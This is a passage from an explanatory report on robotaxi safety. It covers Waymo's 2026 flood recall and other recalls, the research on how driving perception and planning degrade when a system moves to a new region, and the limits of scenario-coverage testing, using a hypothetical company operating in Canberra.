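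A company whose test schedule doesn't account for these patterns can underestimate how often its cars will meet animals. Megan C notes that animal collisions in Australia peak in winter and that the danger is greatest around dawn, dusk and at night. In the earlier example, twenty test cars met about ninety large animals in a month of driving around Canberra. If the company tested in January, midsummer in Australia, and stopped at 5 p.m. each day, it could record far fewer and enter that low figure in its safety case as the local rate.

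## Why did a robotaxi drive into a flooded road it had detected?

On 20 April 2026, floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, swept an empty Waymo robotaxi off the road and into Salado Creek. The car had detected the water and slowed down, but it kept going. Its error was in how it responded to the hazard, whereas Volvo's system had trouble recognising kangaroos at all.

Waymo began commercial driverless rides in San Antonio on 24 February, only eight weeks before the flood, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026). Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date* reports that another of its cars, also empty, had already been caught in high water about two weeks before the creek incident.

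### The flood and the recall

Waymo gave its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the form manufacturers use to notify the American regulator of a defect. The car came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit, where it "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The same day, Waymo restricted when and where its cars could drive. Its Safety Board decided on a recall on 24 April, and the company filed the form in early May. The form's chronology starts on 20 April and omits the car that got caught earlier that month.

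The recall covered all 3,791 Waymo cars able to operate without a human driver, in every city, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. A car in Phoenix would presumably have responded to a flood the same way, but it was much less likely to encounter one.

According to Waymo, the defect is that on higher-speed roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross. In its letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the regulator NHTSA says that the car may slow and then drive into standing water, but doesn't mention that the car detects the flooding. Someone who read only the letter could easily conclude that the car needed better sensors.

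### Why slowing down was not enough

Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle because it makes the tyres less likely to ride up on a film of water and lose grip. It helps much less in deep water, because whether a car floats depends on its weight and volume rather than its speed. A two-tonne car with a footprint of eight square metres displaces its own weight once the water is roughly 25 centimetres above its underside. The tyres lose most of their grip before that, and a current can then push the car sideways.

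Perception may still have played a part. The phrase "potentially untraversable" suggests that the software could not tell how deep the water was, and a reliable depth measurement might have made the car stop. But the car could have behaved safely without one by stopping when it was unsure. It would have passed a test that checked only whether it detected standing water.

Waymo did not explain in the filing why the defect was limited to higher-speed roads, and it left the space for the cause blank. Speed plausibly matters in two ways. A car braking at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road needs about 40 metres to stop from 40 mph but only 16 metres from 25 mph, so at the higher speed it has to decide farther from the water, with a poorer view of it. Stopping in a lane of fast traffic is also dangerous because the vehicle behind may hit the car.

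A simple model shows how a car could end up stopping on slow roads and driving on along fast ones. Let *p* be the chance that the water ahead is too deep, *L* the harm from driving into deep water, and *c* the harm from stopping. Stopping is the better choice on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, or in other words when

*p* > *c*/*L*.

Suppose the Canberra company's engineers judge that driving into deep water is 1,000 times as harmful as stopping on a quiet street, but only 100 times as harmful as stopping on a fast road. The car should stop on the quiet street if the chance of deep water is above 1 in 1,000, and on the fast road if it is above 1 in 100. In the company's dry home cities, perhaps 1 in 500 patches of water that look like this is deep. Software using that figure stops on the quiet street and drives on slowly along the fast road, which is the correct choice in those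 cities.

At a creek crossing in Canberra after a violent storm, the chance of deep water might be one in 20. Stopping is then the better choice on both roads, but software that still uses the estimate from its home region drives into the creek. The sensors work equally well in both places. Only the frequency of deep water differs, and an ODD does not include frequencies.

Waymo has not published how its software makes this choice, so the model may not describe the San Antonio car. But the model shows that the local flood rate can affect which response is right, as well as how often a car has to respond.

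### How flood-prone is San Antonio?

To estimate such a rate, a company would need to know which roads flood, how often and how deeply. Waymo gave no such figures in its recall filing, and rainfall is a poor substitute. San Antonio's airport recorded 4.42 inches (11 centimetres) of rain on the day of the flood, according to WMMO (2026), while Phoenix, Waymo's first driverless city, gets about seven inches in an average year. But the number of flooded roads a car meets per mile also depends on drainage, creek crossings and how quickly a city closes roads. The city's closure records would be a better source.

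Waymo's cars had two known flood incidents in San Antonio in eight weeks. *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026) puts the service area there at 60 square miles. Two incidents in an area that size suggest that flooding was not a negligible risk, but calculating a rate would require the number of miles driven.

San Antonio may not have been Waymo's first flood-prone city. The company was already driving in Austin, about 80 miles away, in 2025, and its cars later encountered floods in Atlanta and San Francisco. Flooding seems to depend more on the road and the storm than on the city, so a company that classified whole cities as wet or dry would miss much of the risk.

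### Weather limits and new maps

Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from floods. It restricted the weather in which they could operate and changed their maps to exclude fast roads at times and places with a higher flood risk. Like Tesla's limit on night driving, this narrows the ODD but doesn't help a car that encounters the hazard anyway.

The remedy also depends on knowing in advance where floods will occur, which proved difficult in Atlanta on 20 May. More than two inches of rain fell during the afternoon rush hour, and roads flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood alert. An empty Waymo drove into a flooded road and got stuck, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Quartz (2026) quoted Waymo as saying that the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped". Both accounts may be true, since the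 car could have stopped after entering the water.

Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the official alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring. Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main. No forecast would warn of such a flood, so the car would have to rely on its own response.

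Rachael Knudsen, one of the newspaper's videographers, took a Waymo during the storm. The trip should have taken 20 minutes but took two and a half hours, and the car got stuck three times. She also said that it hit one pool of water without slowing as much as she expected, although the pool was not especially deep (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo later said that only one car in Atlanta had needed recovery. By 22 May, the company had suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston because of severe weather, and San Antonio remained closed to riders.

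Waymo said in May that it was working on "additional software safeguards", according to Traffic Technology Today. In its letter of 11 May, NHTSA told the company to describe the final remedy in an amended report, but no amendment appears to be public as of early December 2026. Waymo may have changed the software in the meantime, but until it describes the change, a regulator in another city can assess only the weather limits and the maps.

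### When stopping causes the problem

On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded streets across San Francisco. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), but it still had cars on the road when the streets flooded.

At about 10:20 a.m. one of these cars stopped on Oak Street, where water spouting from manholes had flooded two lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the car blocked one of the few passable lanes and made the traffic jam worse. A bystander who filmed it complained that it was standing in the shallowest of the flooded lanes. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) attributes traffic jams to several of the company's cars.

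Stopping would have saved the car in San Antonio. On Oak Street, stopping protected the robotaxi but held up everyone behind it, possibly including emergency vehicles. About 15 minutes later, firefighters rescued two people from cars stranded in floodwater elsewhere in the city. The Oak Street car would have passed a test that only required it to stop before deep water. A better test would also check whether the car leaves room for others, or turns round while it still can.

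A storm also makes many cars stop at the same time. Edward Frazer, a passenger, wrote that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach Waymo's support staff. He guessed that too many people were calling at once.

The guess is plausible. If 100 cars each pull over ten times in 90 minutes, they make about 670 stops an hour. If each stop takes three minutes of a support worker's time, the company needs 33 people working without a break. On a dry day, if each car needs help once every ten hours, one person can handle all 100 cars and be idle half the time. The numbers of cars and minutes are invented, but they show why a company can't infer from ordinary days that it has enough support workers for a flood.

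Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. By then its cars and passengers were scattered around a flooded city, and the suspension did not get them home. The following week it acted earlier, pausing service from 4 a.m. on 23 November because of forecast storms and king tides, the highest tides of the year (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

Pausing service early avoids stranded cars, but people who still have to travel may drive themselves through the same water. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If anything like that advantage holds in heavy rain, every pause puts people who drive instead at greater risk, which a count of robotaxi crashes omits. The added risk was probably small on 23 November, because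 city officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. It would be larger if Waymo paused service at every forecast of rain.

### School buses and construction zones

Some of Waymo's other recalls concerned school buses and roadworks, which are common across the United States, so these recalls had nothing to do with local conditions.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
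| 25E084, December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped or slowed for a school bus, then drove on too early | Software update, November 2025 |
| 26E035, June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | Software update, June 2026 |
| 26E086, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | In development; no freeway driving for now |

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the school bus problem began with an August 2025 software release that changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. The cars have a feature that stops them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. After the release, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a stopped school bus as being in the way, and the car drove past while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo knew of 12 resulting citations and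 no collisions.

The feature had existed before without causing this behaviour, so even thorough tests of the earlier version might have given no warning. The old evidence could become unreliable without the cars moving to a new city.

The construction zone failures happened in places Waymo knew well. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking off a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the Bay Area events happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

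Wrong priorities thus contributed to the school bus failures and perhaps to the construction zone failures. The flood failure looks similar, since the car detected the water but gave it too little weight. Consulting residents might have alerted Waymo to San Antonio's creek crossings, but it would have been little use for the school bus and construction zone failures, because every American developer knows about school buses and traffic cones. Engineers could have looked for wrong priorities by testing situations in which two of the car's rules conflict, and by repeating the tests after each software release.

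Neither software update seems to have fully solved the problem. Austin's school district reported five more school bus incidents in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations occurred after Waymo said the update was in place.

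All the cars had the construction zone update by 29 June, but Waymo recorded 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways starting on 11 November, and that Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide.

The repeated failures showed up quickly because the cars pass school buses and roadworks all the time. A software fix for flooded roads would be harder to check in service. If Waymo installed one at the start of a dry season, months without an incident would be weak evidence that it worked, because the cars might not have encountered a flooded road.

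## How much does perception degrade when a system moves to another region?

Kangaroos and flooded creek crossings are extreme cases of geographic domain shift. A model trained in one region can do worse in another because the scenery, the mix of objects or the right response is different. Researchers measure this effect by training a model in one place and testing it in another, and their results vary widely. One driving model's plans led to 19 times as many collisions in Singapore as in Boston, where it was trained, while another's led to about a quarter fewer.

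### Three kinds of shift

Let *x* be what the sensors record and *y* the right answer, such as the label "pedestrian" or the response "keep left". The training data then have a joint probability distribution, which splits up in two ways:

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*y* | *x*) × *P*(*x*) = *P*(*x* | *y*) × *P*(*y*).

Here *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of an answer given the picture, and *P*(*x* | *y*) is the probability of a picture given what is really there.

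In **covariate shift**, the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not:

*P*home(*x*) ≠ *P*new(*x*), with *P*(*y* | *x*) unchanged.

A robotaxi moved to Canberra must still detect pedestrians, but they now appear against straw-coloured verges and eucalypts. Its perception model may fail because it was trained on few such images.

In **label shift**, the classes look the same as before but occur at different rates:

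*P*home(*y*) ≠ *P*new(*y*), with *P*(*x* | *y*) unchanged.

Suppose a large animal is 50 times as likely as a shrub to produce a certain dim shape on the verge. If one in 10,000 of these roadside objects is an animal in the company's home cities, the shape has a 0.5 per cent chance of being one. If the rate in Canberra is one in 100, the chance there is 34 per cent. As in the flood example, software that keeps the home rate will respond wrongly. Engineers who know both rates can correct the estimate without retraining the model, but the correction fails if the training data contained no kangaroos, because *P*home(*y*) is then zero and the model has not learned what a kangaroo looks like.

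In **concept shift**, the same picture calls for a different answer:

*P*home(*y* | *x*) ≠ *P*new(*y* | *x*).

On an empty two-lane road, a car should keep right in Boston and left in Singapore or Canberra. Training a model on more data from Boston would only make it more confident in keeping right, which is wrong in the other two cities.

The categories overlap. Label shift also changes *P*(*y* | *x*), as the example of the dim shape shows, so it helps to reserve the term "concept shift" for cases where a rule or the meaning of a label differs. A move to another country usually brings all three kinds of shift at once, which makes it difficult to tell how much each contributed to a drop in performance.

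### Familiar animals at unfamiliar sites

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) describes an early experiment that came close to isolating covariate shift. Beery, Van Horn and Perona used 57,868 images from 20 camera traps (fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement) in the American Southwest. They trained models on images from ten sites, then tested them on images from different days at those sites and on images from nine new sites. The species were the same and their overall mix was similar, so the main changes were in background and lighting.

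| Task | Known sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the animal from the whole picture | 19% errors | 41% errors |
| Naming it from a picture cropped to the animal | 8% errors | 20% errors |
| Finding the animal (mean average precision) | 77 | 71 |

Cropping out most of the background cut errors by more than half, but the models still made over twice as many at new sites as at familiar ones. Their ability to find animals carried over to new sites much better than their ability to name them. Detection was measured by mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that rises as a detector finds more objects and falls as it raises more false alarms. When only the most confident frame from each short burst was counted, the score was about 85 at both familiar and new sites. This is encouraging for cars, which usually capture an animal in many frames.

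Training on more images from the same sites barely improved accuracy at new sites. The model correctly identified 80.6 per cent of animals in cropped images when trained on a quarter of the images from each site, and 83.4 per cent when trained on all of them.

The experiment avoided new species and new regions, so it probably understates what a car would face in Australia. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reports that accuracy in a new region sometimes "falls off catastrophically", partly because of species the model has never seen. It proposes combining a general animal detector with a small set of labelled local images. *WildIng* (2026) studies the same problem using pictures from the African savanna and the American Southwest.

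### German cars and American pickups

Detectors can lose most of their accuracy in a new region even for cars, which are in every driving dataset. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, compared five datasets, including KITTI, recorded around Karlsruhe in clear daylight, and Waymo's, recorded in Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View. The detector used lidar to draw a three-dimensional box around each car.

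The test counted a car as found only if the predicted and true boxes had an intersection over union above 0.7, meaning that the volume they shared was more than 70% of the volume they covered together. On nearby, unobstructed cars in the Waymo data, the detector trained on German data scored 11.9 out of 100, while one trained on Waymo's own data scored 85.3.

The German detector could still find cars. The researchers also ran the test in the other direction, using detectors trained on foreign data to find German cars. These detectors found the cars but drew boxes of the wrong size, so they did about as well as the local detector when the researchers accepted looser boxes.

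Lidar reaches only the near side of a car, so the detector has to guess where the far side is from the cars it was trained on. The best-selling car was a four-metre Volkswagen Golf in Germany and a five-metre Ford pickup in America. If the detector predicts a box 4.3 metres long, 1.8 wide and 1.5 high for a pickup measuring 5.3 by 2.0 by 1.9, the overlap is only 11.6/20.1, or 0.58, even when the predicted box lies entirely inside the true one, and the pickup counts as missed. In the overhead version of the test, which ignores height, the overlap is 0.73 and the pickup counts as found. This may be why the German detector scored much higher on that version, with 45.2.

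The researchers then tried several corrections:

| Detector, tested on nearby cars in Waymo's data | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained on German data, unchanged | 11.9 |
| Same, with the average size difference added to every box | 16.2 |
| Same, retrained on German scenes with the cars resized to the American average | 53.3 |
| Same, retrained on ten labelled American scenes | 70.9 |
| Same, with each detected car's true size filled in | 77.1 |
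| Trained on Waymo's data | 85.3 |

Filling in the true sizes shows that size explained most of the loss in this pair of datasets, but it can't be done on the road, where the true sizes are unknown. The datasets also used different lidars, so geography wasn't the only difference. Resizing the cars in the German training data required only average car dimensions from America, which a vehicle registration office could supply.

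The correction worked because a pickup is a larger version of something already in the detector's training data. If the Canberra company's training data contain no kangaroos, its engineers have nothing to resize. The approach that used ten labelled scenes is more promising for them, provided that the scenes include kangaroos.

### The same word for different things

In the third early experiment, *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six image-recognition systems, five of them commercial, on photographs of 117 kinds of object from homes in 54 countries. A system got credit if any of its five best guesses was right. Accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher for the United States than for Somalia or Burkina Faso.

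Some objects looked different from the ones in the training data. For example, the systems suggested bread, cheese and other food when shown soap from a home in Nepal. Other objects appeared in unusual settings, such as toothbrushes outside bathrooms. A few labels changed meaning. "Refrigerator" sometimes referred to pots that a family used to keep things cool, a small case of concept shift. Popular training sets had few images from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and their makers had usually collected the images with English search terms.

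Road labels such as "bus" or "roadworks" can likewise cover quite different objects in two countries.

### From Boston to Singapore

Recent work often tests end-to-end driving models, in which a single network turns camera images into a planned path. Most of it uses nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore. The usual score is the average distance, over the next three seconds, between the model's planned path and the human driver's actual path. The model never steers the car, so the test misses errors that build up as a car drifts from its lane.

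In *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) trained the LAW planner in one of two cities and tested it in the other without adjusting it. They also replaced its standard image network with networks pretrained on unlabelled images. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) used the SparseDrive planner. In *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which process images and text together.

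| Model trained in Boston | Path error in Boston | Path error in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| LAW, standard image network | 0.60 m | 5.86 m |
| LAW, image network first trained on unlabelled driving pictures | 0.79 m | 0.95 m |
| SparseDrive | 0.61 m | 1.06–1.32 m |
| Vision-language planner | 0.15 m | 1.13 m |

The rows come from different set-ups, so figures can be compared only within a row. Even the same planner can give different results, so no single figure describes how much performance degrades in a move from Boston to Singapore. In *RoCA* (2025), for example, SparseDrive had an error of only 0.54 metres after that move.

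When LAW with its standard network moved from Boston to Singapore, the share of planned paths that would have hit something rose from 0.32 to 6.19 per cent. It barely changed when the move was from Singapore to Boston. Naeinian and colleagues suggest that models trained in right-hand traffic perform worse when driving on the left. That seems likely to matter, but it can't explain why one direction was so much worse, because both involve a change of side. With one of the larger image networks they tested, the proportional loss was bigger going to Boston. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be chance.

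Pretraining on driving images cut the Singapore error from 5.86 to 0.95 metres, and the collision rate was lower there than in Boston. But the images came from nuScenes, so pretraining may have included unlabelled images of Singapore's streets. The ratio between the two cities' errors can also be low because the planner is poor in both. When the pretrained planner was trained in Singapore, its error was 2.50 metres there and 3.50 metres in Boston, a ratio of only 1.4.

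Location within a city also matters. After SparseDrive was moved to Singapore, its planned collision rate was 0.51 per cent in Holland Village and 0.10 per cent in Queenstown, although its path errors in the two districts differed by less than a quarter. Letting the model adjust itself while driving recovered 10 to 36 per cent of the lost path accuracy, depending on the district.

Cui and colleagues looked inside the model for the source of the loss. They paired similar scenes from two cities, replaced part of the model's internal activity in the new city with the activity from the matching home-city scene, and measured how far the planned path shifted. They then retrained only the parts whose replacement shifted the path most. This left a smaller gap between cities than the other adaptation methods did in all six of their main comparisons.

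### Larger models and more varied data

Training on more varied data narrows the gap fairly reliably. When Naeinian and colleagues trained the standard version of LAW on both cities, its error on a mixed test was 0.69 metres, close to that of single-city models tested in their own cities. *Beyond Features* (2025) reports a similar pattern for software that predicts how other road users will move. A model trained around Stuttgart outperformed the locally trained model in Sunnyvale, California, where there was less data. Adding the small Californian dataset to the German one improved results in both places.

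*Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, 2026) reaches the conclusion in its title using a model trained on up to 263,000 driving scenarios. It measured how unexpected new scenes were, given what the model had learned, which is not a direct measure of safe driving. The camera-trap study is a partial exception, because going from two training sites to ten made little difference at new sites, though the study predicts that far more sites would help.

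The evidence that network size alone helps is weaker. The largest image network that Naeinian and colleagues tried was trained on general images, and its error still rose from 0.59 metres in Boston to 3.61 metres in Singapore. A much smaller network trained on driving images did better. Industrial models are far larger and trained on far more data. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), the British company Wayve has shown that large models can drive in a new city without local data if that city resembles the ones they were trained on. For cities with very different traffic, the models still need examples of local driving.

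Scale also seems to help more with recognising objects than with deciding what to do about them. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) built the *ScenePilot-4K* dataset from online driving videos covering 63 countries and regions. They trained a vision-language model on 200,000 Chinese samples and tested it on samples from Europe, Japan and Korea, the United States, and a group of other countries. In each test, it identified the type of road user correctly about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for a model trained and tested on a mix of regions. It chose the correct driving action only 12 or 13 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the mixed model. Concept shift may explain part of this larger drop, because the right action depends more on local traffic rules and habits than a road user's appearance does.

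Synthetic pictures offer a cheaper way to add variety. In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) used labelled scenes from Singapore to generate new pictures in the style of Boston. A detector trained only on Singapore scored 10.2 mAP in Boston, and the synthetic pictures raised this to 13.1. The method keeps the road layout and the labelled objects from the original scene so that the old labels still fit. It therefore can't introduce an animal that the original scenes lack, such as a kangaroo if Phoenix streets were made to look like Canberra.

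Nearly all of this progress concerns vehicles and people. The labelling software behind ScenePilot-4K looked for five types of road user, from lorries to pedestrians, and no animals. *DRAFE* (2026) describes a contest on detecting objects in a new city. Nine of the contest's ten classes were vehicles, and the other was "person". *Rethinking Pre-Training and Augmentation for Zero-Shot Cross-City Object Detection* (2026), whose method won a traffic-camera contest with 47.5 mAP, names vehicles as one of the things that differ between cities. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) points out that most public driving datasets also cover only a few cities. These datasets provide little evidence about whether a modern detector trained elsewhere would find a kangaroo.

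### What an average score hides

A single overall figure can hide a detector's failure on a local hazard, even when the test includes that hazard. Suppose the Canberra company tests its detector on 100,000 labelled objects in its home cities and another 100,000 in Canberra. Each test includes 100 large animals, mostly deer in the home cities and kangaroos in Canberra. Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds.

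| Class | Objects in each test | Recall at home | Recall in Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 80,000 | 95% | 95% |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 19,900 | 90% | 90% |
| Large animals | 100 | 90% | 20% |
| All objects | 100,000 | 94.00% | 93.93% |

The detector now misses 80 of the 100 animals instead of 10, yet overall recall falls by 0.07 percentage points. If clearer weather in Canberra improved vehicle recall by 0.1 percentage points, the detector would find 80 more vehicles and overall recall would rise.

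Mean average precision normally gives each class equal weight, so it is less likely to hide a failure on a rare class. With ten classes, a 70-point fall in one lowers the average by seven points. Equal weighting doesn't help if the list has no class for animals, or if a few kangaroos share a class with thousands of easily detected dogs. The company should report the score for kangaroos separately, along with the number of examples.

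### How Waymo prepares for a new city

Robotaxi companies can reply that they have already moved between cities many times. By July 2026, Waymo was open to the public in more than ten cities and had begun driverless operation in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, with employees as the first passengers. It opened to the public in Las Vegas later that year, and in October it announced that it had extended the service to the airport. Waymo uses what it calls a "generalizable Driver" instead of building a new system for each place.

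The academic results don't refute this. The Boston training data in the nuScenes experiments amount to about two hours of driving, while Waymo reports 270 million autonomous miles. Waymo's cars also combine cameras with lidar and radar. Most importantly, the models in the experiments usually aren't adjusted to the new city, whereas Waymo looks for problems and makes changes before it opens service there.

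According to Waymo (2023), people first drive a few cars manually to give the system context about the area. The cars then drive themselves with specialists on board, who report local peculiarities to the engineers. Meanwhile, the engineers run the software in a virtual replica of the city to see how well it generalises. Waymo began the manual phase in Sacramento in February 2026.

Quartz reported that the company prepared for snow in Denver with training runs in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York. Like Volvo's trip to film kangaroos, this approach works for hazards the company already has in mind.

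When Waymo (2025) announced driverless operation in San Antonio and four other cities, it said that it compares its driving with a "proven baseline", identifies "any unique local characteristics" and refines the system as needed. Five months later, one of its cars slowed down for a flooded road in San Antonio, then drove into the water. Either Waymo had not identified flooding as a local problem, or the changes it made in response were not enough.

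Waymo (2026) publishes its crash data and methods, and reports a 93 per cent reduction in injury crashes involving pedestrians. It also says the system passes a formal safety review before deployment, and it has published the acceptance criteria. This is substantial evidence of safety around the people its cars usually meet. But a fleet-wide crash figure can't show whether the cars detect a particular local animal, and moving between American cities involves less change than moving to Canberra, where traffic keeps left.

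The Canberra company could measure that directly. If its test cars detected in time 81 of the ninety large animals they encountered, recall would be 90 per cent, with a margin of error from roughly 82 to 95 per cent. Ninety encounters would be more than enough to reveal a fall to 20 per cent, but too few to establish that the detector finds 99 per cent of kangaroos.

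## What does full scenario coverage leave unmeasured?

The Canberra company can learn from ninety encounters how well its cars detect kangaroos, but its safety case must also address thousands of other situations. The usual evidence for those is a scenario coverage figure, which depends heavily on how the engineers divide the possible situations into scenarios.

### How engineers calculate coverage

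Suppose the company wants to test what its cars do when an animal enters the road ahead. Its engineers choose six attributes and list the values each can take:

| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Main road, suburban street, reserve road, roundabout, car park | 5 |
| Weather | Dry, damp, rain, fog | 4 |
| Light | Day, dusk, night | 3 |
| Animal's size | Cat, dog, deer, cow | 4 |
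| Where it starts | Left verge, right verge, in the lane | 3 |
| Car's speed | Ten bands of 8 km/h, from 0 to 80 km/h | 10 |

There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 10 = 7,200 combinations, and complete coverage means testing each one at least once. A less demanding target is to test every pair of values, such as "dusk" with "reserve road", at least once. That takes at least 50 tests, because there are 50 pairings of a speed with a place and each test contains only one of them. If 50 tests are enough, they cover 100 per cent of pairs and 0.7 per cent of combinations.

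A colleague from Canberra then points out that kangaroos hop, so the engineers add a seventh attribute for how the animal moves, with the values "walks", "runs" and "hops". This raises the number of combinations to 21,600. If every earlier test used a dummy moving at walking pace, complete coverage falls to a third, although the vehicle has not changed. Coverage of pairs falls only to 86 per cent (362 of 420 pairs), and twenty more tests would restore it. Neither drop measures how much risk the kangaroos add.

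Dividing a continuous value such as speed into bands also introduces an error in where the vehicle appears to pass or fail, as Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024) point out in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*. For example, one band might run from 64 to 72 km/h, with an animal 27 metres ahead and the same hard braking as in the earlier stopping distances. At 68 km/h, the middle of the band, the automated car stops with about half a metre to spare, but at 72 km/h it hits the animal at roughly 22 km/h. The whole band would still be marked as covered after a single test at 68 km/h.

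Other methods involve similar choices. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) describes a measure based on tags, which are labels for relevant aspects of the ODD. Users must choose the scenario categories, the tags, and how many scenarios in each category need each tag. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) starts from yes-or-no features, so *n* independent features produce 2<sup>*n*</sup> classes, and twenty features produce more than a million. The method keeps the number manageable by using trees to remove impossible combinations, such as overtaking on a road with only one lane. However, an engineer who has only worked with deer might also remove combinations in which an animal hops.

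Developers can also borrow a list of scenarios. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford and the self-driving company Nuro, uses 95 types of conflict from a large American study of human driving. People labelled some of the recordings by conflict type, a vision-language model labelled more, and a smaller model learned to predict the labels from data the car's software had already computed. Measuring coverage of a large fleet's recordings this way takes far fewer resources. But the list classifies conflicts mainly by how paths meet, as in rear-end and head-on crashes, so a fleet could score well on it without ever encountering a kangaroo.

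### From coverage to the chance of failure

Zhao and colleagues, whose paper on the statistics of scenario testing supplied the four levels of scenario detail, list four open questions about such testing. They ask when testing should stop, how much risk remains afterwards, whether scenario tests improve safety more than the same amount of random driving, and how simulator errors affect the safety claim.

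A coverage target sets only a conventional stopping point for testing. The Canberra engineers could stop after 50, 7,200 or 21,600 tests, depending on which target they chose. Zhao and colleagues argue that the decision to stop should depend on how much residual risk the assessors will accept, so somebody has to estimate that risk.

They propose measuring it as the probability of failure per scenario (pfs), the chance that a scenario drawn at random from actual operation ends in failure. The assessor decides whether "failure" means a crash, a near miss or something else. If engineers divide the ODD into *n* types of scenario, then

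pfs = *Op*<sub>1</sub>*θ*<sub>1</sub> + *Op*<sub>2</sub>*θ*<sub>2</sub> + … + *Op*<sub>*n*</sub>*θ*<sub>*n*</sub>,

where *Op*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of real driving that belongs to type *i*, and *θ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the chance that the car fails in a scenario of that type. The earlier calculation of kangaroo crashes, *e* × *f*, is one term of such a sum, counted per mile instead of per scenario.

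Full coverage means that the testers have tried every scenario type on their list. It doesn't measure how often each type occurs or how likely the car is to fail in it. If the car fails in one in five versions of a scenario, it still has an 80 per cent chance of passing a single test. The frequencies have to come from elsewhere, so *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) treats exposure as a separate measure from coverage.

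Engineers can test more of the dangerous versions and then correct the risk estimate for the oversampling, a technique called importance sampling. To make the correction, they need to know how often those versions occur in real driving. If the Canberra company uses frequencies from its home cities, its risk estimate will be sound for those cities.

### Scenario tests against random driving

It seems obvious that targeted tests should find more faults than random driving. Zhao and colleagues show that this depends on where the fault lies. Their model assumes that the car has one fault, which causes failure in a share *q* of real scenarios. Once a test reveals the fault, engineers remove it without introducing another. (The repeated failures of Waymo's cars around school buses show how generous that assumption is.)

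After *t* scenarios drawn at random from real driving, the chance that the fault is still undetected is (1 − *q*)<sup>*t*</sup>, so the expected pfs is *q*(1 − *q*)<sup>*t*</sup>. For targeted testing, the *q* inside the brackets becomes the chance that a test of each type reveals the fault. If the tests are split equally among *n* types, the fault affects only one of them, and the tests of that type are no harder than real driving, then targeted testing gives a lower expected pfs than random testing when that type makes up much less than 1/*n* of real driving, and a higher one when it makes up much more.

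Suppose the Canberra company runs 10,000 tests, either as random driving in Canberra or as 100 tests of each of 100 listed types. If each mile counts as one scenario, kangaroo crossings make up one scenario in 1,000, as in the earlier example. The car fails in one crossing in 50, so *q* is one in 50,000. For comparison, a second fault has the same *q* but occurs only while the car is following another vehicle, which takes up half of all driving.

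| Fault affects | Chance of finding it by random driving in Canberra | Chance of finding it with 100 tests per type |
|---|---|---|
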